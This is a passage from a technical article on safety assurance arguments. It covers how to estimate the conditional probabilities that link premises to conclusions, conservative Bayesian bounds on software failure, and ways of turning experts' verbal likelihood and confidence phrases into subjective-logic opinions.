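The error would do harm if the manufacturer used the same test suite for its next detector, because a pessimistic figure chosen to protect one safety claim would create unjustified confidence in the premise of another. An assessor should therefore label a conservative conditional as usable only for reasoning from the premise to the conclusion, and supply a best estimate for any calculation in the other direction.

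Full disbelief also distorts spending decisions. The relevance of the test suite, the gap between the two conditionals, is 0.92 under full disbelief but 0.52 when estimated from the records. A manager using full disbelief to choose between a better test suite and a better camera would overvalue the test suite by more than 75%.

### Arguing for the value

Instead of assuming what happens when a premise fails, engineers can build something that deals with the failure and then argue that it works. This is the approach of Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*. They start from a safety contract, which states that for every input i that satisfies the assumptions A, the output of the model M satisfies the guarantees G:

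for all i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

The contract covers only the inputs for which the assumptions hold. Herd, Zacchi and Burton therefore split the top-level claim into two supporting claims. The sufficiency claim is that the system meets its guarantees when the assumptions hold, which supplies the positive conditional. The resilience claim is that the system still meets its requirements when the assumptions do not hold, which supplies the negative conditional. Each claim can have its own evidence, so reviewers can inspect the negative conditional as part of the argument.

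Their example is a classifier that must not miss roadworks signs, so that an automated car can return control to its driver. They assume that the camera works properly and that noise and weather stay within the specification. In tests, the classifier recognised 500 signs and missed 10, which gives a positive conditional of (0.977, 0.020, 0.004). The resilience claim is that the car can detect a violated assumption and switch the function off. They suppose that nothing is known about such measures yet, so they enter (0, 0, 1). Their opinion about the assumptions is (0.874, 0.051, 0.075), which projects to 0.911.

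Herd, Zacchi and Burton arrive at 0.98 for the top-level claim. This is 500/510, the b/(b + d) of the positive conditional, so their example has the problem of the blank, and the result would be the same if the assumptions were certainly false. Their table lists the resilience claim at 0.5. With that figure, the law of total probability gives 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 = 0.936, or about three times as much doubt. They warn that the 0.98 hides considerable uncertainty, and they also report the lower end of a 95 percent interval, 0.896. That bound depends only weakly on the assumptions and would still be about 0.74 if they were known to be false.

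Suppose the engineers test the shut-off mechanism by staging 50 violations, for example by smearing the lens, and it works 46 times. The resilience claim becomes (0.885, 0.077, 0.038), and with a consistent base rate, the top-level claim comes out at 0.975. This is lower than the 0.980 obtained when the resilience claim was left blank, even though the test evidence is good, because the blank assumed more resilience than the tests could show. If the assessor had started with full disbelief, the same evidence would have raised the figure from 0.892 to 0.975, as good evidence should.

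For this to work, the conclusion should be about the safety of the car. The guarantee in the example is that the function does not miss signs, but a function that has been switched off recognises none. Switching it off protects people only if the driver takes over. The sufficiency claim should also be about the car's safety, because the deduction requires both conditionals to have the same conclusion.

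Staged tests also cover only the violations that somebody thought of. Herd, Zacchi and Burton relate their conditionals to ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise from a system's limitations or from foreseeable misuse. They equate the cases in which the assumptions fail with the standard's unknown scenarios, but some of these cases, such as a dirty lens, are well known. The 46 successes out of 50 come from known violations, and the shut-off mechanism may do worse on unexpected ones. For those, the assessor must again choose a prior.

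### Worst cases from partial beliefs

Reliability engineers have a more systematic way to be cautious, in which an expert states only a few beliefs and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, consider software that acts only on demand, such as a system that shuts down a reactor. Its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is unknown. They note that experts struggle to give even one or two points of their probability distribution for such a quantity, let alone all of it. The paper therefore starts with a single point, the expert's confidence 1 − x that the pfd is at most y.

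A safety case for the whole plant needs the probability that the software fails on a randomly chosen demand, which is the expected value of the pfd. With probability 1 − x the pfd is at most y, and with probability x it may be anything up to 1. The worst case puts all of the first share at y and all of the second at 1:

expected pfd ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

This calculation applies the law of total probability. The premise is the expert's claim about the pfd, and the conclusion is that the software handles the next demand. The calculation pessimistically assumes that the software is certain to fail if the premise is false. One minus the bound is (1 − x)(1 − y), the same kind of product that Bloomfield and Rushby use for steps in an argument.

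Bishop and colleagues wanted to know whether the bound could justify a kind of reasoning they had met in practice. Someone who is 99 percent confident that the pfd is below 10⁻⁵ decides to claim only 10⁻³, and treats this weaker claim as certain. With x = 0.01 and y = 0.00001, the bound is 0.01001. That is ten times worse than the supposedly safe 10⁻³, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent of doubt. To reach a target t, the doubt must satisfy:

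x ≤ (t − y)/(1 − y)

Strengthening the claim barely helps if the expert's doubt stays the same. For a target of 10⁻³, the expert must be 99.91 percent confident in a claim of 10⁻⁴, 99.901 percent confident in a claim of 10⁻⁵, and still 99.9 percent confident in a claim that the software is perfect.

Similar figures came up in the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, when the software in the primary protection system was supposed to have a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review then found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could support a stronger claim. Bishop and colleagues recall some participants reasoning that, because they were reasonably confident in 10⁻⁴, they could treat 10⁻³ as true. Nobody recorded how confident they were, and by Bishop and colleagues'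 bound they would have needed 99.91 percent confidence in 10⁻⁴. Extensive tests after licensing did support 10⁻³.

Assuming that the software always fails if the claim is false is often far too pessimistic, and knowing even a little about that case can lower the bound a great deal. Suppose reviewers are 85 percent confident that a detector misses at most 5 percent of obstacles. If it is assumed to miss every obstacle when they are wrong, the bound on its expected miss rate is 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 1, or about 19 percent. If they can show that it would miss at most 30 percent even then, the bound falls to 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.3, or about 9 percent.

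Operating experience helps even more. Bishop and colleagues call the conservatism "very unforgiving" until there is extensive evidence of failure-free working. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for the worst case after testing. Under this solution, 4,602 demands without failure lower the bound on the expected pfd from 0.01 to 0.0000108 for the expert who is 99 percent confident in 10⁻⁵. Software with a pfd of 1 would have failed on the first demand, so the worst case can no longer place the 1 percent of doubt there. It now places the doubt at a pfd of about 0.00023, which is high enough to raise the expected pfd but low enough that the software would survive the tests about a third of the time.

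These methods are called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states the probability that the pfd lies in each of several ranges. Many priors fit those statements, and the method finds the one that gives the worst result after updating on the evidence. That prior always concentrates its probability on a few single values. Salako and Muhammad stress that the assessor believes the statements about the ranges, not this prior.

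Assuming so little requires more testing. With a uniform prior, an assessor needs 4,602 demands without failure to show that software has a 99 percent chance of handling its next 46 demands. Salako and Muhammad kept only what the uniform prior implies about three ranges, divided at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and assumed the worst within them, which raised the requirement to 46,861 demands.

With only two ranges, a single observed failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, however many successes accompany it. This happens because the worst-case prior may place all the probability of the favourable range at a pfd of exactly zero. One failure rules that value out, and all the remaining probability can lie close to a pfd of 1. The same happened in earlier work by Strigini and Povyakalo, who gave a probability that the software has no faults and specified nothing else. Salako and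 Muhammad argue that the zero accurately reflects how little the assessor has claimed. To avoid it, the assessor needs evidence for a middle range, in which the software is very reliable but imperfect.

They also describe the conservatism as "relative, not absolute". The worst prior for predicting future demands differs from the one that Zhao and colleagues found for putting an upper limit on the pfd, so no single prior is conservative for every question. The negative conditional raises the same difficulty, since full disbelief is conservative for a forward inference but distorts a backward one. The worst-case prior also depends on the statistical model. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives worst-case priors for tests whose outcomes may influence one another, and these priors differ depending on whether the observed failures were consecutive.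 Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can significantly affect the result.

Bloomfield and Rushby use conservative Bayesian inference to explain how regulators can certify aircraft that nobody could test for long enough. With no other information, n hours without failure give only about an even chance of another n. They write that with 95 percent prior confidence that the system has no critical faults, another 10 × n hours without failure become likely. Before any testing, that prior makes the chance of surviving any period at least 0.95, because a system without critical faults never fails critically. After n hours without failure, the chance of surviving another 10 × n is at least 0.964. Testing has therefore reduced the worst-case chance of failure from 5 percent to 3.6 percent, and the rest of the confidence comes from the prior. Bloomfield and Rushby accept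 that this prior confidence needs its own justification, which they look for in the assurance case.

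## Mapping words for likelihood and confidence to belief and uncertainty

If an organisation has no records or measured error rates, it can ask engineers who know similar systems. In a review of ways to obtain probabilities for Bayesian networks, Renooij (2001) notes that experts' knowledge and experience are often the only source. Many engineers would rather say "very likely" than "0.9", so someone has to assign each phrase values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

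A word for likelihood does not show how much evidence supports the judgement. An engineer who has followed fifty components with inadequate test suites, and seen half of those components do well, may call the next one's chances "about even", but so may an engineer who has never come across such a component.

The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of the evidence (which way it points) from its weight (how much of it there is). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change makes a similar distinction when it reports likelihood and confidence in separate sets of words. One likelihood word and one confidence word are enough to specify an opinion, because belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1, leaving only two numbers to choose once the base rate is fixed.

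It is easy to misapply the word for confidence when judging a conditional. An engineer who thinks the test suite is almost certainly adequate may report "low confidence" in the negative conditional, which supposes that the suite is inadequate, because that supposition seems far-fetched. The word should describe how much the engineer knows about components whose test suites are inadequate.

### Nine words for likelihood and five for confidence

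Pope and Jøsang put the words on a grid, with likelihood along one side and certainty along the other. The likelihood words divide up the projected probability and the certainty words divide up the uncertainty, u. Jøsang (2016), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic*, uses these words:

- Likelihood: absolutely not, very unlikely, unlikely, somewhat unlikely, chances about even, somewhat likely, likely, very likely, absolutely.
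- Confidence: no confidence, low confidence, some confidence, high confidence, total confidence.

Each of the 45 cells has a code. Cell 7D, for example, means "unlikely" with "low confidence", which the 2005 version worded as "Unlikely and Very Uncertain".

Pope and Jøsang don't give numerical ranges for the words, but they make the cells at the edges narrow to leave room for opinions that are almost vacuous, almost dogmatic or almost certain. They suggest that an organisation could take its categories from the CIA analyst Sherman Kent's list of probability words, from the Admiralty Scale that British police intelligence uses, or from psychological experiments.

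Once the words have numbers, the conversion to an opinion is short. Write E for the projected probability and a for the base rate, so that E = b + a × u. Solving for belief and disbelief gives:

b = E − a × u

d = 1 − E − (1 − a) × u

For example, an organisation might set "likely" at E = 0.75 and "some confidence" at u = 0.4. With a base rate of 0.5, "likely, with some confidence" becomes b = 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55 and d = 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, or (0.55, 0.05, 0.4).

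Substituting these into the formulas for the Beta distribution removes the base rate altogether:

α = W × E/u

β = W × (1 − E)/u

A given phrase therefore always stands for the same curve, as Pope and Jøsang point out. "Likely, with some confidence" is Beta(3.75, 1.25) whatever the base rate. The base rate determines how much of each parameter comes from the prior and how much from evidence. At a base rate of 0.5, the prior supplies one imaginary observation for the claim and one against, which leaves evidence of 2.75 in favour and 0.25 against. At 0.7, the evidence is 2.35 in favour and 0.65 against. So an expert who uses the same phrase about two claims with different base rates is reporting different evidence for each, probably without realising it.

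### Combinations that cannot occur

Belief and disbelief can't be negative, and this limits the uncertainty:

u ≤ E/a and u ≤ (1 − E)/(1 − a)

Suppose that "unlikely" means E = 0.25 and "very uncertain" means u = 0.7. With a base rate of 1/3, the opinion is (0.017, 0.283, 0.7). With a base rate of 2/3, no valid opinion exists, because belief would be 0.25 − 0.467 = −0.217. Somebody with very little evidence has to stay close to the base rate. Here the uncertainty and base rate already contribute 0.47 to the projected probability, and belief can only add to that. With these numbers, no opinion can be both "unlikely" and "very uncertain" if the base rate is above about 0.36, which includes the usual default of 0.5.

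In Jøsang's example, tuberculosis is rare, so a doctor can say with high uncertainty that a patient is probably not infected, but it would be wrong to say with high uncertainty that the patient is likely to be infected. If one person in a hundred has the disease and "likely" means a probability of 0.75, the uncertainty can be at most 0.25/0.99, or about 0.25. With W = 2, the doctor needs the equivalent of about six observations before they can call infection likely.

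An organisation also has to decide whether its words stand for points or ranges. Pope and Jøsang use ranges. They allow a phrase if any part of its cell represents a possible opinion, and they convert it to the centre of that part. Suppose the cell for "unlikely, very uncertain" covers projected probabilities from 0.15 to 0.35 and uncertainties from 0.55 to 0.85. The centre of the possible part then depends on the base rate:

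| Base rate | Projected probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 2/3 | none | none |

The number assigned to "unlikely" increases as the base rate rises, until the phrase becomes impossible. If each phrase is mapped to a point instead, the numbers stay fixed, but more phrases are impossible.

Pope and Jøsang would exclude impossible phrases from the menu because they are logically inconsistent. For elicitation, it may be better to let the expert choose an impossible phrase and then ask about it. An engineer who insists that a component is unlikely to stay within its limit, but admits to knowing very little, probably disagrees with the base rate. If the software greys out the cell, the engineer will pick a neighbouring one and nobody will learn about the disagreement.

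### Four decisions and six levels of confidence

Cyra and Górski ask the assessor for a decision instead of a likelihood. The assessor calls a statement acceptable, tolerable, opposable or rejectable, and adds one of six levels of confidence, from "lack of confidence" to "for sure". With even spacing, the decision words have the values 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the confidence levels go from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They had no evidence that even spacing was right, and refitted the values in an experiment.

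The conversion uses belief (Bel) and plausibility (Pl), the two quantities of Dempster–Shafer theory. Plausibility is the most that belief could become if further evidence were all favourable, so it equals 1 minus disbelief. If Dec is the value of the decision and Conf the value of the confidence, then:

Bel = Conf × Dec

Pl = 1 − Conf × (1 − Dec)

Disbelief is Conf × (1 − Dec), and uncertainty is 1 − Conf. The phrase "with high confidence tolerable" has Conf = 0.6 and Dec = 2/3, so its belief is 0.4 and its plausibility is 0.8. Written as an opinion, this is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

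No base rate enters the formulas, so every combination is possible. The four phrases with "lack of confidence" all become (0, 0, 1), since without evidence there is nothing to base a decision on, so the 24 phrases give 21 different opinions. When software converts (0, 0, 1) back into the two values, the formula for Dec is zero divided by zero, and Cyra and Górski set Dec to 1 by convention. A spreadsheet of exported decisions without the confidence column would then show "acceptable" beside claims that have no evidence.

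The levels of confidence are easier to judge as numbers of cases. With a W of 2, an opinion with confidence Conf is equivalent to 2 × Conf/(1 − Conf) observations:

| Confidence words | Conf | Uncertainty | Equivalent observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of confidence | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Very low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Low | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| High | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Very high | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 |
| For sure | 1 | 0 | infinitely many |

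The three recorded components with inadequate test suites give the opinion (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which is exactly the scale's value for "with high confidence opposable". Few engineers would claim high confidence from three components, which suggests that the scale's words are too strong for their numbers, at least when the opinions are used alongside others calculated from counts.

The scale also has a large gap at the top. Herd and colleagues use (0.95, 0, 0.05) as their positive conditional, which is equivalent to 38 observations. The closest phrase is "for sure acceptable", which converts back to the dogmatic opinion (1, 0, 0). A scale for safety work would benefit from more levels between "very high" and "for sure", where most decisions about a critical system are likely to fall.

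### Issuing an assessment in four steps

Cyra and Górski give assessors a procedure:

1. If there is no evidence for or against the statement, issue "lack of confidence" and stop.
2. Otherwise, weigh the evidence for accepting the statement against the evidence for rejecting it, and choose the decision word that fits the ratio.
3. Estimate how much more evidence it would take to become sure of that decision, and choose the confidence word to match.
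4. Combine the two words.

In their software, the assessor can also drag a marker across a triangle whose corners are belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The words change as the marker moves, and bars show the three values.

The examples come from PIPS, the system for personalised health services. One statement is that the medical devices conform with the European Medical Devices Directive. If the evidence shows that the devices meet the requirements well but nobody has formally certified them yet, the assessment is "with very high confidence acceptable", or (0.8, 0, 0.2). If the devices meet most of the requirements but fail a significant one, and the evidence is substantial but incomplete, the assessment is "with high confidence opposable", or (0.2, 0.4, 0.4).

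The second assessment seems too generous. A device that fails a significant requirement does not conform, however many others it meets, so a belief of 0.2 in its conformity is hard to justify. Step 2 weighs the evidence for a claim against the evidence against it, which works for a claim about a tendency. But one solid counterexample is enough to refute a claim that every requirement is met. An assessor should determine which kind of claim it is before choosing the decision word.

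Another statement is the assumption that patients will not deliberately enter false data. The assessor is inclined to accept it but can think of situations in which it might fail, and is sure that these are all the relevant ones. The resulting rating is "for sure tolerable", or (0.67, 0.33, 0). Here "tolerable" seems to describe how often the assumption holds, and "for sure" how completely the assessor has surveyed the possibilities. A calculation with opinions, however, will treat the answer as based on so much evidence that no uncertainty remains, which is not quite what either term describes.

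The software also converts calculated opinions back to the nearest words. Under Cyra and Górski's rule for alternative arguments, two independent arguments that each make a claim "with high confidence acceptable" combine into a belief of 0.84, which Cyra and Górski correctly report as "with very high confidence acceptable". If one argument supports acceptance and the other rejection, both with high confidence, their formula gives (0.24, 0.24, 0.52). The total confidence is 0.48, and the nearest word is "low". Cyra and Górski say that opposing arguments with the same confidence result in "lack of confidence", but their formula leaves no confidence at all only when both arguments are "for sure".

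*Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments* also uses experts' decisions about the lowest-level claims and their confidence in those decisions. The framework converts these into Dempster–Shafer values and calculates the values for the remaining claims. A survey of safety experts provided preliminary validation.

### Where the likelihood grid and the decision scale disagree

The two designs can turn the same values into different opinions, even though each has one scale for direction and another for amount. For a direction of 0.75, an uncertainty of 0.4 and a base rate of 0.5, the likelihood grid gives (0.55, 0.05, 0.4). The formulas for the decision scale, with Dec = 0.75 and Conf = 0.6, give (0.45, 0.15, 0.4). Both opinions are equivalent to three observations, but the ratio of favourable to unfavourable observations is 11 to 1 for the grid and 3 to 1 for the decision scale.

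They differ because they answer different questions. The grid asks how probable the claim is, taking everything into account, including what the expert would assume where evidence is missing. The decision scale asks what share of the existing evidence is favourable. In symbols:

E = Conf × Dec + (1 − Conf) × a

When confidence is low, E stays near the base rate whatever the decision. For Dec = 0.75 and Conf = 0.6, E = 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.65.

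Suppose an expert judges that the evidence is three to one in favour, and an analyst enters 0.75 as a likelihood. The opinion becomes (0.55, 0.05, 0.4) instead of (0.45, 0.15, 0.4), losing two thirds of the disbelief. This happens because the grid assumes that 0.75 has already been shifted towards the base rate, and it reverses a shift that never happened. For a safety claim, this error is dangerous because it understates the disbelief. If the evidence were three to one against, the same mistake would overstate it.

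The opposite error is to enter an overall probability of 0.75 as a decision. The software then applies the base rate to a figure that already includes it. With a base rate of 0.5, the projected probability falls to 0.65, which is less dangerous, but with a base rate of 0.9 it would rise to 0.81.

The wording of the question has to match the formula behind it. For the grid, an analyst could ask, "All things considered, how likely is it that such a component stays within its limit?" For the decision scale, the question should be closer to "Of what you have seen or read about such components, how much suggests that they stay within their limits?" Asking both helps to catch errors. If an expert answers 0.75 to both with moderate confidence and a base rate of 0.5, at least one of the answers should be reviewed.

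### Verdicts on extreme cases

Neither design was made specifically for conditionals. Cyra and Górski's assessors judge the warrant once, and the type of argument determines what follows if a premise is false. Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024), in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, express the relation between premise and conclusion as two logical formulas and attach a separate degree of belief to each. The first is "if P, then C". The second is its converse, "if C, then P", which is logically equivalent to "if not P, then not C".

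Let s be the belief in the inference and t the belief in the converse. For a single premise with belief b_P and disbelief d_P, Dempster–Shafer theory gives:

b_C = s × b_P

d_C = t × d_P

Whatever is not belief or disbelief in the conclusion C is uncertainty. If the premise P is certainly true, belief in C is s, and if P is certainly false, disbelief in C is t. The analyst can therefore obtain both values by asking the expert for two verdicts on C, one supposing that P is beyond doubt and one supposing that P is definitely false. The belief in the first verdict gives s, and the disbelief in the second gives t. This spares the expert the odd question of whether an implication is true.

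The formulas match Cyra and Górski's rule for a merely sufficient premise when t is zero, and their rule for a necessary one when t equals s. But t can take any value, so an expert can be more confident in one direction than in the other.

However, each verdict then contributes only one number. For the obstacle detector, the records gave (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) if the test suite is adequate and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) if it is not, so s = 0.90 and t = 0.4. The formulas leave out the disbelief of 0.06 in the first opinion and the belief of 0.2 in the second, because a rule of the form "if P, then C" can't also express some evidence that P leads to the failure of C. With the reviewers' opinion of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) about the test suite, the formulas give (0.72, 0.04, 0.24), while deduction from the full conditionals gives (0.76, 0.10, 0.14). The formulas ignore the three adequately tested components that exceeded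 their limits, and the resulting disbelief is less than half that from deduction.

When a conclusion has several premises, Idmessaoud and colleagues consider how far each premise alone supports it and how far all of them together support it. Herd and colleagues observe that eliciting these judgments takes more effort, and prefer to combine the premises first and then use one pair of conditionals.

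### Calculating with words alone

All these methods turn words into numbers and then multiply the numbers. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* objects that the numbers are often "a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs". If "very high" could equally well be 0.8 or 0.9, a result that depends on the choice reflects the encoding as well as the system.

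Idmessaoud and colleagues therefore present a purely qualitative method alongside their numerical one, with its own way of collecting and propagating judgements. It uses the theory of qualitative capacities, a counterpart of belief functions for scales that have an order but no distances. On such a scale, "very high" is above "high" by no defined amount, so grades cannot be multiplied. Two grades can only be combined by taking the lower or the higher.

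When three factors must all hold and each has "very high" confidence, the confidence in the result depends on how the three grades are combined. Taking the lowest grade gives "very high". Encoding each grade as 0.8 and multiplying gives 0.51, which is closest to "high" on Cyra and Górski's scale. Rounding to the nearest word after each multiplication gives "low", because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 is rounded to "high" (0.6), and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 is then rounded to "low".

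The differences are greater for long arguments. With ten factors graded "very high", the product is 0.11 if that grade is encoded as 0.8 and 0.35 if it is encoded as 0.9, so a small change in the encoding triples the answer. The lowest grade is "very high" under either encoding, but it would be the same for one factor or a hundred, even though small doubts accumulate in a large argument. The qualitative method therefore identifies the weakest link reliably but doesn't account for the number of links. That seems a serious loss when deciding whether a reactor or a vehicle is safe enough, though it may not matter when deciding which part of an argument to improve first.

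Idmessaoud, Farges and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning*, elicit qualitative and quantitative uncertainty in the same session. They consider the start of a project, when the product owner has only an assurance case template and must choose between techniques of varying maturity for making a machine-learning component robust. If the qualitative and quantitative calculations favour the same technique, the choice does not depend on the number assigned to "very high".

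Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, uses a language called Certus. An assessor writes something like "I have very high belief that this claim is true", where "very high" stands for a fuzzy set, to which numbers belong to varying degrees. A value of 0.9 might belong fully and 0.75 only partly. This avoids the sharp cell boundaries of a grid, where a tiny change in a number can change the word. But someone still has to decide how fully each number belongs to the set, so the question of what people mean by "very high" remains.

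### A scale with words and numbers together

Another way to avoid converting words is to print the numbers beside them. Linda van der Gaag, Silja Renooij and colleagues did this in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (1999), after existing methods had worked badly for a large network about the treatment of oesophageal cancer. Their scale is a vertical line with percentages on one side and seven verbal anchors on the other:

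| Words | Percentage |
|---|---|
| Certain (almost) | 100 |
| Probable | 85 |
| Expected | 75 |
| Fifty-fifty | 50 |
| Uncertain | 25 |
| Improbable | 15 |
| Impossible (almost) | 0 |

The expert can mark any point on the line, including points between the anchors. The question beside each line describes a situation in words instead of using the notation p(C|P), and questions that share a conditional distribution appear together so that the expert can compare the answers. Van der Gaag and colleagues found that they could collect many probabilities quickly this way. This speed matters because an assurance case of average size may need several hundred conditional judgements.

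For the obstacle detector, both questions could appear on one page. The first would be, "Consider a component whose test suite covered its operating conditions. How likely is it to stay within its missed-detection limit?" The second would be the same question about a component whose test suite left out some conditions. An engineer who marks 90 for the first and 85 for the second will see at once that they have rated the test suite's coverage as nearly irrelevant.

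The scale doesn't record the amount of evidence, so it can supply E but not u. To get u, the analyst has to add a question about confidence, and should first change the anchor "uncertain", which means a probability of 25 percent on this scale but a lack of evidence in Pope and Jøsang's grid. An engineer who knows from long experience that a component works one time in four would choose "uncertain" on this scale, but is not uncertain in the grid's sense.

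### Both conditionals for the obstacle detector

Suppose the manufacturer had no service records and its reviewers had to answer in words. If they assume that the test suite is adequate, they can base their answer only on the number of tests and their earlier doubts about ageing cameras. If they assume that the suite has a gap, they can recall a few detectors that coped with untested conditions and rather more that did not, though none was much like this one.

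For the likelihood grid, let "very likely" be 0.90, "somewhat unlikely" 0.40, "high confidence" u = 0.15 and "low confidence" u = 0.70. The decision scale keeps its even spacing. With a base rate of 0.5, the reviewers' answers become:

| Supposition | Scale | Words chosen | Opinion | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite adequate | Likelihood grid | Very likely, high confidence | (0.825, 0.025, 0.15) | 0.90 |
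| Suite adequate | Decision scale | With very high confidence acceptable | (0.80, 0, 0.20) | 0.90 |
| Suite inadequate | Likelihood grid | Somewhat unlikely, low confidence | (0.05, 0.25, 0.70) | 0.40 |
| Suite inadequate | Decision scale | With low confidence opposable | (0.13, 0.27, 0.60) | 0.43 |

The reviewers' opinion about the test suite projects to a probability of 0.85. By the law of total probability, the component stays within its limit with a probability of 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.825 on the grid. The decision scale gives 0.83, so the choice of scale hardly matters here.

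A verbal rating can become impossible if the software computes a consistent base rate for the conclusion. On the grid, the words fix the projected probabilities, so with a base rate of 0.5 for the premise, the consistent base rate is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65. The overall result is still 0.825, but "somewhat unlikely, low confidence" is no longer possible, because a projected probability of 0.40 now limits uncertainty to 0.40/0.65, or about 0.62. The reviewers would have to claim a little more evidence than they think they have, or keep the base rate at 0.5.

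On the decision scale, the words fix belief and disbelief, but the projected probabilities change with the base rate. With the consistent base rate of 0.467/0.6 = 0.78, the positive conditional projects to 0.96 and the negative one to 0.60, and the overall result rises from 0.83 to 0.90. The reviewers judged the evidence about inadequately tested components mostly unfavourable, but the software gives those components a better than even chance. This is a milder form of the problem with a blank negative conditional, and it produces no error message. Reviewers who answer in decision words should therefore set the base rate of the conclusion themselves.

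## Checking the scale and the experts against outcomes

The designers of both verbal scales simply chose the numbers behind the words. Checking such numbers is called calibration, but authors use the term for three activities. Some find out which numbers people have in mind when they use or read a phrase such as "very likely". Others adjust a formula until its results match the verdicts that assessors reach on their own. A third group compares stated probabilities with what actually happens. If an engineer gives each of fifty claims a probability of 90 percent, about 45 should prove true.

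Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at another. A team could agree that "very likely" means 0.9 and still use it for claims that turn out to be true only half the time. A formula that matched the team's verdicts perfectly would then reproduce the team's errors.

### Fitting a formula to assessors' verdicts

Cyra and Górski fitted a formula to verdicts in their experiment. They recruited 31 final-year master's students in information technology, who had a good background in logic and attended a two-hour lecture on assurance arguments. Each student worked with one of three rules: the rule for necessary premises, the weighted average or the rule for alternative arguments. They left out the rule for merely sufficient premises because it resembles the one for necessary premises.

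Each student received five small arguments. For the two rules that use a warrant, the student first rated the warrant. Cyra and Górski then supplied randomly chosen ratings for the premises, or for the alternative arguments, and the student rated the conclusion. Each argument had ten sets of ratings, so each student gave 50 verdicts. Each student then repeated ten of them to measure consistency.

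Only 24 questionnaires were usable: eight for alternative arguments, ten for the weighted average and six for necessary premises. Cyra and Górski excluded one student who had cheated on the repeats, others who had left answers out, and others whose answers seemed unreasonable, such as accepting a conclusion with high confidence when the premises were "with high confidence rejectable".

They then fitted a separate scaling function, s, for each rule. It has six adjustable constants, four for the intermediate levels of confidence and two for the intermediate decisions. The ends of each scale stay at 0 and 1, and straight lines join the points in between. The calculated rating of the conclusion is:

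s⁻¹(rule(s(rating 1), …, s(rating n)))

s turns the ratings into numbers, the rule combines them, and the inverse of s turns the result back into a rating. Cyra and Górski chose the constants that brought these results closest to the students' verdicts. The table gives root-mean-square differences, where 1 is the distance between neighbouring words on the scale.

| Rule | Student's first and repeated verdicts: confidence | Student's first and repeated verdicts: decision | Student and formula: confidence | Student and formula: decision |
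|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative arguments | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| Weighted average | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| Necessary premises | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The formula typically missed a student's confidence by about one word, for example "high" instead of "very high". On the evenly spaced scale, that is the difference between three equivalent observations and eight. Each student's own answers were inconsistent by nearly as much, and Cyra and Górski conclude that these data allowed no better fit.

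That conclusion is too generous. If each verdict contains some random error, the difference between two verdicts contains two such errors and is typically √2 times as large as one. A perfect formula would add no random error, so it would miss a verdict by only the difference between two verdicts divided by √2. For confidence in alternative arguments, this limit is 1.03/1.41 = 0.73, compared with the actual 1.06. The formula comes close to the limit only for decisions about necessary premises, where the limit is 0.62 and the actual figure is 0.66. Part of the gap probably reflects differences between students, since one formula covered a whole group. If students remembered their first answers, that would also have made the limit look lower than it is.

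Cyra and Górski tested the formula on the same verdicts they had used to fit it. With six constants, it can't overfit 300 or more verdicts by much, but those verdicts came from only six to ten people per rule, and the formula might do worse with other people. Removing the unreasonable answers also improved the apparent fit.

Each rule has its own set of fitted constants, so the constants can't be treated as definitions of the words. If a rule lowers confidence too sharply, the fitting can compensate by raising the number for "high", and that number then reflects a fault in the rule as well as the meaning of the word. The premise ratings were random and the experiment involved no real outcome, so it couldn't show whether a student's verdict on the conclusion was right.

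The design suggests a quick consistency check for conditionals. The reviewers of the obstacle detector put the chance that it stays within its limit at 0.90 if the test suite is adequate and at 0.40 if it isn't. If someone also asks them for the chance when the suite is equally likely to be adequate or inadequate, they should answer 0.65, by the law of total probability. A reviewer who says 0.80 needs to revise at least one of the three answers.

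### What people understand by probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 percent and "unlikely" as one below 33 percent. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey of how the public interprets these terms. The survey collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from the panel's reports and gave a best estimate, a lower bound and an upper bound for the probability each sentence was meant to convey.

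In every sample, people placed the terms closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70 percent, according to Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university. One group of participants received the panel's table of definitions along with the sentences. For the other group, the sentences themselves gave the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The percentages of estimates that agreed with the panel's definitions were:

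| Term | Definitions in a table | Range beside the word |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16 | 32 |
| Unlikely | 37 | 43 |
| Likely | 38 | 48 |
| Very likely | 19 | 37 |

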